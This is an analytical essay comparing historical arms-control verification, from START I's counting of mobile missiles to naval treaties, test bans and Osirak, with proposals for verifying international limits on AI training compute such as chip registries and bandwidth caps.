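The United States and its allies controlled the air and flew some 1,500 strikes against Scud targets. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 mobile launchers, more than twice as many as Iraq was thought to have. In the *Gulf War Air Power Survey Summary Report* (1993), Keaney and Cohen found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed any. Pilots on patrol saw launches on 42 occasions but found a target they could attack on only eight. Iraq did fire less often after the first ten days, perhaps because the search made its crews spend more time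 hiding.

A treaty inspector has an easier task than an air force, which must find a launcher within minutes. The inspector needs only an accurate total and can wait until the launchers return to base. Even the SS-25 had a recognisable garage, with a sliding roof through which it could fire. But the Scud search showed that, even in open desert, satellites and aircraft alone can guarantee little when a country is determined to hide its launchers, so a treaty on mobile missiles would need the owner's help.

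### How START I made mobile missiles countable

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, provided that help. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in July 1991, and it took effect in December 1994. It limited each country to 6,000 warheads, of which no more than 1,100 could be on mobile ICBMs. The Soviet Union had 618 warheads on mobile ICBMs, so the treaty didn't force it to cut its mobile force, but the limit prevented unlimited growth.

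The treaty's most important check was at the factory. American inspectors lived beside the plant at Votkinsk, where Soviet workers assembled the SS-25 missile, and could watch its gates around the clock. They could examine any departing vehicle large enough to carry one. The treaty provided for similar monitoring at a plant in Pavlohrad, Ukraine, which had made the SS-24, and at one in Utah.

Inspectors could then keep a running account:

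missiles now = missiles declared at the start + missiles produced − missiles launched or destroyed

Each mobile missile also had a unique identifier. If inspectors found one that wasn't in the records, that would prove a violation, even if they hadn't located every other missile. The treaty capped spare missiles for mobile launchers at 250, because a country with many spares might reload its launchers or equip hidden ones. The starting figure was the weak point of the account, because monitoring a factory can't reveal missiles made and hidden before the monitoring began.

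START I also limited where the launchers could be:

- Road-mobile launchers had to have their bases in declared "restricted areas" of no more than 5 square kilometres, with at most ten launchers in each.
- They could carry out routine movements within larger deployment areas of up to 125,000 square kilometres, about the size of Mississippi.
- Missile trains had to have their bases in declared garrisons, of which each country could have no more than seven.
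- Up to seven times a year, one country could ask the other to display some of its mobile launchers in the open, with their garage roofs open, so that satellites could count them.
- Inspectors could visit the bases to check the declared numbers.

These rules reduced the secrecy that protected mobile missiles from attack. The negotiators preserved some of it by allowing either country to disperse its launchers from their bases in a crisis, provided that it notified the other. In normal times, the launchers returned to small areas that satellites and inspectors could check. Each government could therefore know how many mobile missiles the other had without always knowing where they were.

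## What did other arms limits shift, and where?

The 1972 freeze probably didn't create the Soviet mobile missiles, but some other limits clearly moved military work elsewhere. After the main naval powers limited battleships in 1922, they competed in cruisers. Germany went abroad to develop weapons that the Treaty of Versailles banned. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere in 1963, then carried out twice as many tests underground as they had done in total before then. Iraq built a larger nuclear programme in secret after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, although historians disagree about whether the attack delayed an Iraqi bomb.

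### Cruisers instead of battleships

The Washington Naval Treaty (*Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament*, 1922) capped the total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. Japan could have three tons for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. The treaty also stopped nearly all new construction of capital ships for ten years. It defined a capital ship as any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, above 10,000 tons or with guns above 8 inches. Article XI limited warships that were neither capital ships nor aircraft carriers to 10,000 tons each, but no article limited how many of them a country could build.

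The negotiators had discussed such a limit, but according to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, the dispute over smaller ships became so heated that they gave up on capping the ships' number or total tonnage. They based the ceiling of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns on Britain's existing Hawkins class, and navies soon adopted that ceiling as their standard design. Pen and Sword's *Warships After London* adds that France and Japan took particular advantage of the gap, building cruisers and long-range submarines to make up for having fewer battleships.

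Building more cruisers was legal, and rivals could see it because no shipyard can hide a 10,000-ton ship. The exact size was harder to check, and Japan's Myōkō class exceeded the limit by about a tenth. A cruiser was a poor replacement for a battleship in a fleet battle. A shell's weight rises roughly with the cube of its diameter, so a 16-inch battleship shell weighed about eight times as much as an 8-inch cruiser shell. But cruisers were worth having anyway because they could scout and protect trade routes.

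Britain suffered from the generous ceiling. It wanted 70 cruisers to police its empire and couldn't afford that many of the largest size, according to Weapons and Warfare. It sought lower limits at Geneva in 1927, where the talks failed, and again at London in 1930. The London treaty extended the pause on battleships by five years and capped cruisers, destroyers and submarines as well. Naval Gazing (2019) gives these limits for cruisers:

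| | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers (guns above 6.1 inches) | 18 ships | 15 ships | 12 ships |
| Light cruisers (smaller guns) | 143,500 tons | 192,200 tons | 100,450 tons |

Britain and Japan had already built or started as many heavy cruisers as the treaty allowed them, so neither could add more. But a light cruiser could still weigh 10,000 tons, so Japan and the United States built very large ones, including USS Brooklyn, with 15 guns of about 6 inches. Japan designed its Mogami class to take 8-inch guns later, and fitted them after the treaty had expired.

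From 1930, the London treaty also counted aircraft carriers of every size. The Washington treaty had counted only those above 10,000 tons, and Japan had begun a smaller one, the Ryūjō, that would have been exempt. The London treaty's text, in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, also prohibits fitting existing battleships with landing decks.

A substitute could prove more important than the weapon that was limited. The Washington treaty let the United States finish two battlecruisers as aircraft carriers instead of scrapping them, and within 20 years carriers had replaced battleships as the most important warships. The naval powers took another eight years to agree on a cap for cruisers, and the cap lasted only six. France and Italy never accepted it, and Japan left the treaty system at the end of 1936.

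### German weapons developed abroad

The Treaty of Versailles (1919) limited Germany to an army of 100,000 men and a navy of 15,000. It banned military aircraft, tanks, submarines and poison gas. Allied inspectors worked inside Germany, so the German armed forces and their suppliers moved much of the forbidden work to other countries.

German shipbuilders set up a submarine design office in The Hague in 1922, under a Dutch company name. It sold designs to foreign navies, which paid for boats that German engineers could then test. The index to a secret German naval history, in Harvard Law School's collection of Nuremberg trial documents, lists secret construction in Finland, the Netherlands and Spain. One of the Finnish boats, completed in 1933, was practically a prototype for Germany's first new class of submarine. Britain agreed in June 1935 that Germany could have submarines again, and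 the German navy put its first new one into service eleven days later.

Germany moved banned work on aircraft and tanks to the Soviet Union. In the Nanovic Institute's *5 Questions with Ian Ona Johnson*, the historian explains that cooperation began with banned industrial production, particularly of aircraft. The German firm Junkers opened a factory near Moscow. From 1925, according to War on the Rocks' *Sowing the Wind*, the German and Soviet armies set up secret bases where their officers lived and trained together. There was a flying school at Lipetsk, one base for armoured warfare and two for chemical weapons.

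The legality of this work varied. The Versailles treaty banned building or acquiring submarines "in Germany", so a Dutch office that designed submarines for Finland could claim to be obeying it. But German companies breached the treaty by building experimental tanks at home, which they called tractors and shipped to the Soviet base. Admiral Erich Raeder, who had commanded the navy, told Allied interrogators that it had tried to keep to the letter of the treaty, according to the Nuremberg transcript reproduced by PHDN, a French history site. However, the chapter headings of the navy's own secret history, read out at the trial and also reproduced by PHDN (1945), include "Fulfillment and avoidance of the Versailles Treaty".

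Other countries learned about part of this fairly early. In December 1926, the *Manchester Guardian* reported on the Junkers factory and German military dealings with the Soviet Union, and a former chancellor denounced the dealings in parliament. The German government fell the next day. The Allies withdrew their inspectors from Germany the following month, as already agreed, and War on the Rocks says the German-Soviet partnership then grew rapidly. Publicity didn't stop the evasion because the Allies weren't prepared to enforce the treaty.

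Moving the work abroad kept it small. The flying school trained a few hundred airmen in eight years, and the tank base had only a handful of German tanks. Germany gained designs and experienced instructors, but it couldn't build a large force until it began rearming at home in 1933, the year the Soviet bases closed. Even in September 1939, it had only 57 submarines.

The University of Notre Dame's *Historian offers first deep dive into secret German-Soviet alliance that laid groundwork*, an article promoting Johnson's book, claims that Germany could rearm in six years only because of the Soviet partnership. That is hard to prove, since Germany also had a large industrial economy and spent enormous sums after 1933. The partnership very likely saved Germany some years of basic development, which mattered once the German government was willing to break the treaty openly.

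### Nuclear tests go underground

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. According to the National Archives, it allowed underground tests as long as they didn't spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. Monitors abroad could detect explosions in the three banned environments, but small underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes. The Soviet Union wouldn't accept as many on-site inspections as the United States wanted.

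The effect is clear from the yearly counts in *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2016*, by Fedchenko for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. The figures below include the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and group the few underwater tests with those in the atmosphere.

| | Atmosphere, to end of 1963 | Underground, to end of 1963 | Atmosphere, from 1964 | Underground, from 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
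| United States | 217 | 132 | 0 | 683 |
| Soviet Union | 219 | 2 | 0 | 494 |
| Britain | 21 | 2 | 0 | 22 |
| Total | 457 | 136 | 0 | 1,199 |

The treaty changed Soviet testing most. In 1961 and 1962, the Soviet Union exploded 136 devices in the atmosphere and two underground. The United States was already moving its tests underground. Between 1961 and 1963, it conducted 110 tests underground and 43 in the atmosphere or under water. Its tests after 1963 therefore continued a trend, although the treaty ruled out a return to atmospheric testing.

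After the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain moved their nuclear tests underground. Together they averaged about 41 tests a year from 1964 until the last of these tests in 1992, up from 31 a year from 1945 to 1963. Both averages were far below the 177 tests of 1962, when the countries were making up for a three-year pause. Nobody had to uncover the move underground, because the treaty permitted it and seismometers detected most of the explosions.

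The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, argues that the treaty did little to limit the superpowers' arms race but helped slow the spread of nuclear weapons because it made tests much more expensive. Testing underground also limited the size of explosions. The largest underground test ever was about a tenth the size of the roughly 50-megaton bomb that the Soviet Union exploded in the atmosphere in 1961. The superpowers could still develop the smaller warheads they wanted for missiles, so the size limit did them little military harm.

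The treaty greatly reduced fallout, although some underground tests leaked. Moving tests underground mostly succeeded in keeping radioactive material out of the air, but the exception for underground tests defeated any aim of slowing weapons development.

France and China didn't sign the treaty, and together they carried out another 69 atmospheric tests between 1964 and 1980. These tests show a further weakness of the treaty, but they don't count as substitution, because neither country had accepted the limit.

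### Iraq after the Osirak attack

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the larger of two French reactors at Osirak, near Baghdad, before it began operating. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars it from making nuclear weapons, and international inspectors monitored the reactor. But no treaty limited Iraq to that site, so this is a case of force used against a fixed facility rather than a treaty limit.

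Israel feared that Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for a bomb. Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, argues that it was badly suited to this. The most sophisticated bomb design needs about 5 kilograms of plutonium, and estimates of what the reactor could make differ widely:

| Estimate by | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
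|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7½ months |
| Jeremy Tamsett, who defends the attack | 25 kg | 10 weeks |

Reiter thinks inspections would have prevented Iraq from making even the smaller amounts. Making enough plutonium for one weapon would have required about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool. French technicians worked at the site every day, and France could have stopped supplying fuel. Critics such as Roger Richter, a former inspector, replied that Iraq could have worked between inspections or found excuses to keep inspectors out, as it did for a few months in 1980. But some French technicians stayed during that time, and inspectors later accounted for all the fuel.

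After the attack, Saddam Hussein released Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, from prison and told him to build a weapon in secret. Reiter writes that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Those figures are uncertain because they appear to come from Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi scientist whom other insiders have accused of exaggerating. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* gives a smaller, tenfold increase in both staff and money.

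The Soviet intelligence service taught the Iraqis to disguise and disperse their facilities and to block heat that satellites might detect. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, partly so that inspectors could confirm that the Osirak reactor was still in ruins while secret work continued elsewhere. The concealment worked well. According to the Gulf War survey by Keaney and Cohen, the American-led coalition had two nuclear sites on its target list when it went to war in 1991. UN inspectors later found more than 20.

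Tamsett argues that the attack succeeded because Iraq still had no bomb by 1991. He thinks losing the reactor forced Iraq to enrich uranium instead, which was too difficult for it. Reiter replies that Iraq would have had no bomb by 1991 even with the reactor, because it hadn't solved other problems, such as shaping the explosives that set off a bomb. He cites an estimate that the secret programme could have produced enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995.

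In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) used newer Iraqi sources and found evidence for both sides. She concludes that the attack triggered a secret weapons programme that hadn't existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower technical route. A decade later, Iraq was still close to being able to make a bomb. She and Reiter disagree about Iraq's aims before the attack. Reiter thinks Iraq bought the reactor as part of its search for a weapon, and he cites a 1979 order from Saddam to build one. Braut-Hegghammer says in *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief, that the reactor was meant to provide know-how for a possible later reactor, not plutonium for a bomb.

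This disagreement affects how much of the secret programme one can blame on Israel's attack. If Iraq was already determined to have a bomb, it might have turned to hidden sites even without the attack, once inspectors frustrated its efforts at Osirak. Reiter accepts that possibility, but thinks the attack probably made Iraq switch sooner. History News Network's *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* is less critical, saying that the attack devastated the programme, but it agrees that the attack hardened Saddam's wish for nuclear weapons.

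A State Department assessment from August 1981 said Israel's raid on Iraq's nuclear reactor had set Iraq back temporarily but might have increased its interest in a weapon, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear* (2021). The Duelfer Report, a later American investigation of Iraq's weapons, reached a similar conclusion. The loss of the reactor and Iraq's failure to replace it "compelled the Iraqis to pursue a more clandestine uranium enrichment program", according to a passage in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005).

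The evidence that the attack encouraged secrecy is fairly strong. The evidence on whether it delayed Iraq is weaker, because that depends on how fast Iraq would have moved with an intact reactor under inspection. Iraq also spent ten years and a great deal of money on the secret route without producing a weapon.

### The mobile laboratories that didn't exist

The surprise of 1991 made it easier to believe that Iraq was hiding other weapons. On 5 February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that Iraq had at least seven mobile factories for biological weapons, mounted on lorries and railway wagons, and showed drawings of them. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq the following month, but no one ever found such a factory.

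Most of the claim came from an Iraqi engineer in Germany codenamed Curveball. German intelligence passed on his reports, and the CIA didn't question him until a year after the invasion. In 2011, he told *The Guardian* that he had made the story up. The idea wasn't absurd, since Iraq had hidden a biological weapons programme until 1995 and one of its officials had told UN inspectors that he once proposed mobile production.

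Analysts had at least one clear warning about Curveball's account. He said lorries drove through a particular building, but satellite images showed a wall across their path. The presidential commission that investigated the failure, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, found that analysts had explained the wall away as a possible Iraqi deception. UN inspectors visited the site in February 2003 and found the wall was permanent.

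After the invasion of Iraq, soldiers found two trailers that the CIA at first called the strongest evidence yet of a biological weapons programme. American investigators concluded the next year that the trailers had almost certainly been built to make hydrogen, which the Iraqi army used to fill weather balloons.

A claim about mobile equipment is hard to disprove because a failed search says little. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a secret plant exists. If it is fixed, inspectors would find it 90% of the time. If it is mobile, they would find it only 10% of the time. After a search that finds nothing, the chance that the plant exists should be:

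fixed: (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%

mobile: (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 47%

Officials who expect a rival to hide a mobile plant on lorries can easily mistake a lack of evidence for successful hiding, so they have hardly any reason to change their minds. That makes the quality of the original evidence more important, and here it was one man's account.

### How often limits fail

The four moves had little in common apart from their direction.

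| Limit or attack | What grew afterwards | Was it legal? | Cost to the country that moved | When others knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1922 | Cruisers, submarines and carriers | Mostly | Weaker ships for fleet battles | At once |
| German arms, 1919 | Secret development abroad | Partly | Small scale until 1933 | Partly by 1926 |
| Three kinds of nuclear test, 1963 | Underground tests | Yes | Higher cost and smaller explosions | At once |
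| Osirak reactor, 1981 | Secret uranium enrichment | No | A slower, more expensive route | Mostly after the 1991 war |

The four cases in this table are well known because something moved, so they don't show that limits usually fail. A writer who looks for examples of shifts will find four out of four whether one limit in five leads to a shift or four in five do. Four cases drawn at random would be much more informative. All four would show a shift only about 0.2% of the time if the true rate were one in five, compared with 41% if it were four in five.

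Osirak illustrates the problem. Braut-Hegghammer counts it among arguably only three targeted attacks on nuclear facilities up to 2011. The others were the Allied raids on a Norwegian heavy-water plant in 1942–43 and Israel's bombing of a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007. Syria isn't known to have built another reactor, so that attack gives a different impression from Osirak, although Syria's civil war may also have prevented any new attempt. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* also covers cases in which governments considered an attack and decided against it, which helps show what programmes did when nobody bombed them.

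The known cases could also make limits look too successful. A country that evaded a limit without getting caught doesn't appear in the histories. Governments also tend to avoid limits they expect others to evade, so the treaties that exist may be the easier ones to keep. A proper estimate would need a list of all limits, regardless of how they turned out, and would still miss some secret violations.

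Countries have largely kept to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. It bans nuclear explosions everywhere, including underground, where the 1963 treaty still allowed them. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, reviewed in October 2025, the only countries known to have carried out nuclear test explosions since then are India, Pakistan and North Korea, none of which signed the treaty. US officials have accused Russia and China of very small secret tests, but the accusations are disputed.

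The treaty doesn't fully explain the decline in nuclear testing. The Soviet Union had already stopped testing in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992, as the Cold War ended. The treaty also hasn't entered into force, because nine of the states that must ratify it haven't done so. Weapons laboratories have partly replaced nuclear explosions with computer simulations and with experiments too small to start a self-sustaining chain reaction, both of which the treaty allows. These help keep existing warheads reliable, but they are a poor substitute for a full test of a radically new design. No signatory is known to have moved its nuclear explosions elsewhere.

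## Where does the comparison with arms control fail?

Governments have often got round limits on weapons, but an AI developer would have different incentives. A group of chips is far less useful on its own than a missile, needs continuous power and usually belongs to a company, which makes secret or mobile training less likely than mobile missiles were. But a finished model is easy to copy and better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed to train one, which makes such training more likely. The comparison works best at chip factories, where inspectors could count chips much as they once counted missiles, although millions of chips are already in use.

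### A missile works alone and without power

Each SS-25 missile was a complete weapon, so if the Soviet Union had hidden 100 of them and inspectors had found 90, the other ten could still have destroyed ten cities. A computing node, by contrast, is of little use for training a large model unless many others work with it. If inspectors closed 90% of a network that needed two years to train a model, the remaining nodes would need about 20 years. Hiding a few nodes therefore achieves much less than hiding a few missiles, which makes a secret shift of training less likely.

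AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. It allows that superintelligence might be different if whoever built it first gained a lasting advantage. A government that believed this might accept much worse odds than an ordinary company would.

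Power needs also make mobile training much less likely than mobile missiles. A launcher can wait for years with its engine off, but training needs power for weeks or months. BLOOM, a language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which is a steady 150 kilowatts. A run the size of Llama 3.1-405B's would need about 150 times as much.

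The need for power has the opposite effect on large companies, which may openly link several sites when no single site can supply enough. Epoch AI quotes Mark Zuckerberg as saying that Meta would probably build bigger clusters "if we could get the energy to do it".

### Would developers disperse to survive an attack?

The Soviet Union and the United States wanted mobile missiles mainly so that enough of them would survive an attack. Developers who split up training today usually do so because they are short of electricity, and under a limit they would do so to avoid a rule. Both motives are weaker than survival, because a company can instead pay more, wait or comply. This makes dispersal less likely than the comparison with missiles suggests, but only while data centres are fairly safe from attack.

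On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, calls this the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reported that all three sites went offline, disrupting banking and payments. At the end of the month, Iran's Revolutionary Guards declared 18 American companies in the Gulf "legitimate targets", according to Simanjuntak, a fellow writing for the Asia Society.

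RUSI suggests that Iran wanted to make hosting American companies costly, to learn what military work the sites supported and to disrupt daily life. Iran doesn't seem to have been trying to stop AI training. RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the United States or Israel used these data centres for military work.

Amazon advised its customers to move their work to data centres outside the conflict area. A bank can do this fairly easily because its software needs only a small part of a data centre. The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* notes that training can use clusters of more than 100,000 chips. A developer could send a half-trained model abroad within hours, but would then need an idle cluster of similar size.

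The strikes have made smaller, more scattered sites more attractive to governments. *In wartime, megascale data centers may make way for distributed architectures* cites a report by Rina Chandran in Rest of World that countries are considering replacing giant server hubs with smaller, distributed ones. An article in War on the Rocks recommends being able to move and restore computing across data centres and regions after an attack. Bisnow, a property news site, discusses another option for owners, which is to strengthen their existing buildings.

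Portable data centres also have military customers. In The Washington Times (2026), the chief executive of Armada, which sells portable data centres, predicts that two-thirds of data will be generated and processed outside traditional data centres by 2028. He was talking about data from drones and sensors. Most of these proposals aim to protect data and keep services running, so they are weak evidence that anyone will disperse training.

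An owner could make its computing harder to destroy by splitting it among several large, fixed sites. To destroy 90% of the computing in Epoch AI's hypothetical network, an attacker would have to hit 21 of its 23 sites instead of one large campus. This would work even if every address were public, whereas a mobile missile is safe only while the enemy doesn't know where it is. Fear of attack would therefore be more likely to produce several such sites than thousands of hidden ones.

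In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) of the Center for AI Safety argue that data centres should stay vulnerable to sabotage. They defend a policy called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states would threaten to sabotage any rival project that seemed about to produce superintelligence. They think such threats are credible because frontier data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily. They advise states against protecting their projects in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation.

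The usual argument for mobile missiles is that they could make a crisis safer, because a country that expected its missiles to survive an attack had less reason to fire them first. Under Hendrycks and Khoja's policy, by contrast, a project that could survive sabotage would be harder to deter. A government that feared sabotage would have a strong motive to disperse its training, and its rivals would have a strong reason to object. If states began to make serious threats of sabotage, surviving it could matter as much to AI developers as surviving an attack did to missile forces.

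### A finished model is hard to take back

When the Soviet Union had more missiles than a treaty allowed, it could destroy the excess and let American inspectors confirm it, but nobody can verifiably delete an AI model. Barnett calls this an unsolved problem because developers routinely save many copies during training and can easily make more. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a single disk or takes 22 hours to send at 100 megabits per second. Anyone with a copy needs only a few chips to run the model, even if training it took thousands.

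A developer therefore has to keep a training network secret only until the run ends, while a missile force has to stay hidden for as long as its owner wants to use it. Suppose that inspectors take three years on average to find a secret project, with the same chance of success each month. The chance that it stays hidden for t years is:

e^(−t/3)

two-year training run: e^(−2/3) ≈ 51%

20-year missile deployment: e^(−20/3) ≈ 0.1%

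Inspectors who would almost certainly catch the missile force would miss about half of the training runs. Even if they found the network a year after training ended, the developer could keep a copy of the model. This makes secret training more likely, since late discovery might bring a penalty without undoing the violation.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* borrows a standard from nuclear inspections. The paper argues that monitoring equipment on chips doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence. That works well if inspectors see the evidence in time to stop the training run, but less well if they find it after someone has copied the finished model.

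How much a developer gains depends on the model. A hidden run on the scale Rahman considers feasible would probably produce a model weaker than existing ones, so keeping a copy would be worth little. The developer would also need many more chips to run thousands of copies at once, for instance to automate research. But Barnett warns that if someone trained a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to monitor even small clusters able to run it, which might be prohibitively difficult.

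### A training threshold weakens within months

The 1972 limit on missile launchers also weakened over time, because both countries put more warheads on each missile. Soviet land-based missiles carried about one warhead per launcher in 1972 and 4.7 in 1990. A training threshold would weaken by the same factor in about 17 months if algorithms become three times more efficient each year. At that rate, after five years, the length of the Interim Agreement, a run of 10^24 FLOP could produce a model that would take about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP with today's methods.

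At first, this makes a shift less likely, because a developer can improve its models at a permitted size without moving computing. The developer can also let a finished model compute for longer on each problem. Barnett notes that this kind of improvement doesn't count towards a training threshold, though it might also require large clusters. But in later years a secret network becomes more attractive, because it needs fewer chips.

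Regulators would also disagree about which way to move the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and review it regularly. That would keep the rule focused on the largest runs, but it would worsen the problem Dean Ball describes, because more models that are efficient but dangerous would fall below the threshold. The EU AI Act allows changes to the threshold but sets no formula for making them.

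The draft treaty also restricts research to try to avoid this problem. Barnett suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly, and thinks a secret project would struggle to secretly recruit the fairly small number of people who can advance the frontier. Tracking them would become much less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves. Improved missile designs, by contrast, still needed a factory and test flights that satellites could observe.

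### Companies have customers

Armed forces developed the mobile missiles and cruisers, but companies train most of the largest AI models. Companies have investors, outside suppliers and employees who can leave for a competitor, all of which make a large secret harder to keep. They also need to sell their models, and a company that trained a banned model in secret would have trouble offering it to the public without revealing the violation. A secret shift is therefore less likely for a company than for an army, which can benefit from a weapon without selling it.

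A company can openly move its computing more freely than a state can move its missile silos. It can rent a data centre in another country, as Chinese developers have done, or build where power is easier to get. The Soviet Union couldn't have rented silos abroad without a military alliance and a serious crisis. Civilian ownership therefore makes legal moves more likely, especially if only one country limits its data centres.

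Companies can also try to change the rule. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint, and thinks the public might oppose it too as people come to depend on AI. This opposition could lead to weaker limits, which would reduce evasion without making the limits more effective.

This difference might not last. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments will be heavily involved in the most important AI projects and that well-resourced states will be the main threat to an agreement. A state project might have no customers and could order its staff to keep quiet. The secret German and Iraqi programmes would then be a better comparison for it than a company looking for cheap electricity.

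### Counting chips as START counted missiles

The most useful parallel is with START I's inspectors, who counted mobile missiles at the factory gate. Advanced AI chips also come from few factories. The account would be similar:

chips now = chips declared at the start + chips produced − chips destroyed

Scher and Thiergart propose locating the chips, through declarations and inspections or by monitoring the factories, and then tracking them with cameras or location checks. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists factory inspections among ten methods of detecting violations. Inspectors would check how many chips a factory made and whether the chips had any security features the agreement required.

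Such a count would have to be far more accurate than a missile count.

| | Soviet mobile ICBMs, 1990 | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Number to account for | 321 on launchers | About 20 million |
| Number that would matter | One | 544, for a split run of 10^25 FLOP |
| Effect of a 1% error | About three missiles | About 200,000 chips |
| Lawful owners | The armed forces | Companies, universities and individuals |

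Inspectors would have to account for all but about 0.003% of the chips to rule out a 544-chip network. The same margin of error for the Soviet mobile missile force would have been less than a hundredth of a missile. Chips already sold are the hardest to count, and Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile more of them. Governments might also refuse to declare chips in military data centres.

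Smuggling makes the opening figure even less reliable, because smuggled chips may not appear in any formal record. AI Frontiers treats reports of large-scale smuggling to China as evidence that governments can't control access to chips as they control access to plutonium or enriched uranium. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that current export controls include no way to check where a chip goes after it is sold. The smuggling shows that chips get past controls of this kind, but it is weaker evidence that they would get past a registry with regular checks. Wasil and colleagues suggest copying Blue Lantern, a US programme that checks the buyers of exported arms before and after shipment.

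AI chips have lawful private uses, whereas missiles had none, so any missile outside the declared total was a violation in itself. The same chip can be used to answer customers' questions one day and in a banned training run the next. Even with a perfect count, inspectors would still have to find out what millions of chips were doing.

Scher and Thiergart think one promising solution is to limit how fast data can enter and leave a group of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to each other but a slow connection to the outside. That connection would carry enough text to serve customers but not enough data for efficient distributed training.

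Low-communication methods may have weakened this idea since 2024. If the group generates 100,000 tokens a second at 32 bits each, it needs a connection of 3.2 megabits per second. An update for a 10-billion-parameter model, compressed as heavily as Covenant-72B's, would take about 11 minutes to send over that connection. Its 128 chips would take about ten minutes to complete 500 training steps of a million tokens each. If the compression still worked with so many steps between exchanges, the limit would slow the run to about half speed rather than prevent it.

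Barnett says that if inspectors didn't trust any of these checks, governments could switch the chips off and let rivals confirm they were off. That would come closest to a missile treaty, but it would also end the chips' civilian use, so the cost would be enormous.

Chip factories also differ from missile plants. Inspectors at Votkinsk only had to examine vehicles large enough to carry an SS-25, while a chip fits in a pocket. The United States and the Soviet Union each had missile plants, so they could exchange access. Most advanced chips, however, come from Taiwan, whose government China doesn't recognise, so an agreement between Washington and Beijing would also need Taiwan's cooperation on a very sensitive subject.

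AI Frontiers argues that the concentration of chipmaking is temporary because Chinese companies could eventually catch up. Barnett is less worried about new ways of making chips, since manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature. The count could include a second group of factories if their government admitted inspectors, as START covered plants in more than one country, but it would fail if an important factory stayed outside the agreement.

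*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that chip production may be less concentrated by the time equipment for monitoring what chips do is ready and widespread. START's inspectors could rely mostly on cameras, measuring equipment and people at the gate. Governments could start counting new chips in a similar way now, though they couldn't yet verify how owners used them.

### Can governments treat computing as a weapon?

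Milton Mueller, an American scholar of internet governance, rejects the comparison because he sees AI computing as ordinary distributed computing. *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026), from his research group, the Internet Governance Project, sets out the political side of the argument. It responds to the AI company Anthropic, which had said the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI development.

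The group argues that every government and computer company would have to obey a pause, although many would gain by breaking it. Rival states wouldn't want to show each other their most advanced hardware, and nobody could force a large power to comply. A working pause would involve "systematic surveillance and control of ICT [information and communications technology] capabilities worldwide". The group also fears that treating AI as a weapon would give security agencies too much power. It compares this with the 1970s, when the US government classed encryption as a weapon and then tried for decades to keep strong encryption from civilians.

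Mueller's technical objection is weak for today's largest training runs, because an inspector could monitor the specialised chips they use without examining every office computer. The objection becomes stronger as smaller runs become more capable, and Mueller would be largely right if gaming hardware were enough to train a dangerous model. Encryption is also a better comparison for a finished model than for a training cluster, because encryption and finished models are both software that anyone can copy.

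Wasil and colleagues draw on nuclear verification for methods, without assuming that AI is just like a nuclear weapon. They note that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite images to check states' declarations and plan inspections. They also suggest that countries promise not to interfere with each other's monitoring, as in START. They list ways to evade several of their methods, such as putting a data centre inside a power plant, releasing its heat into a large body of water or using older chips. They recommend combining methods because none is reliable alone.

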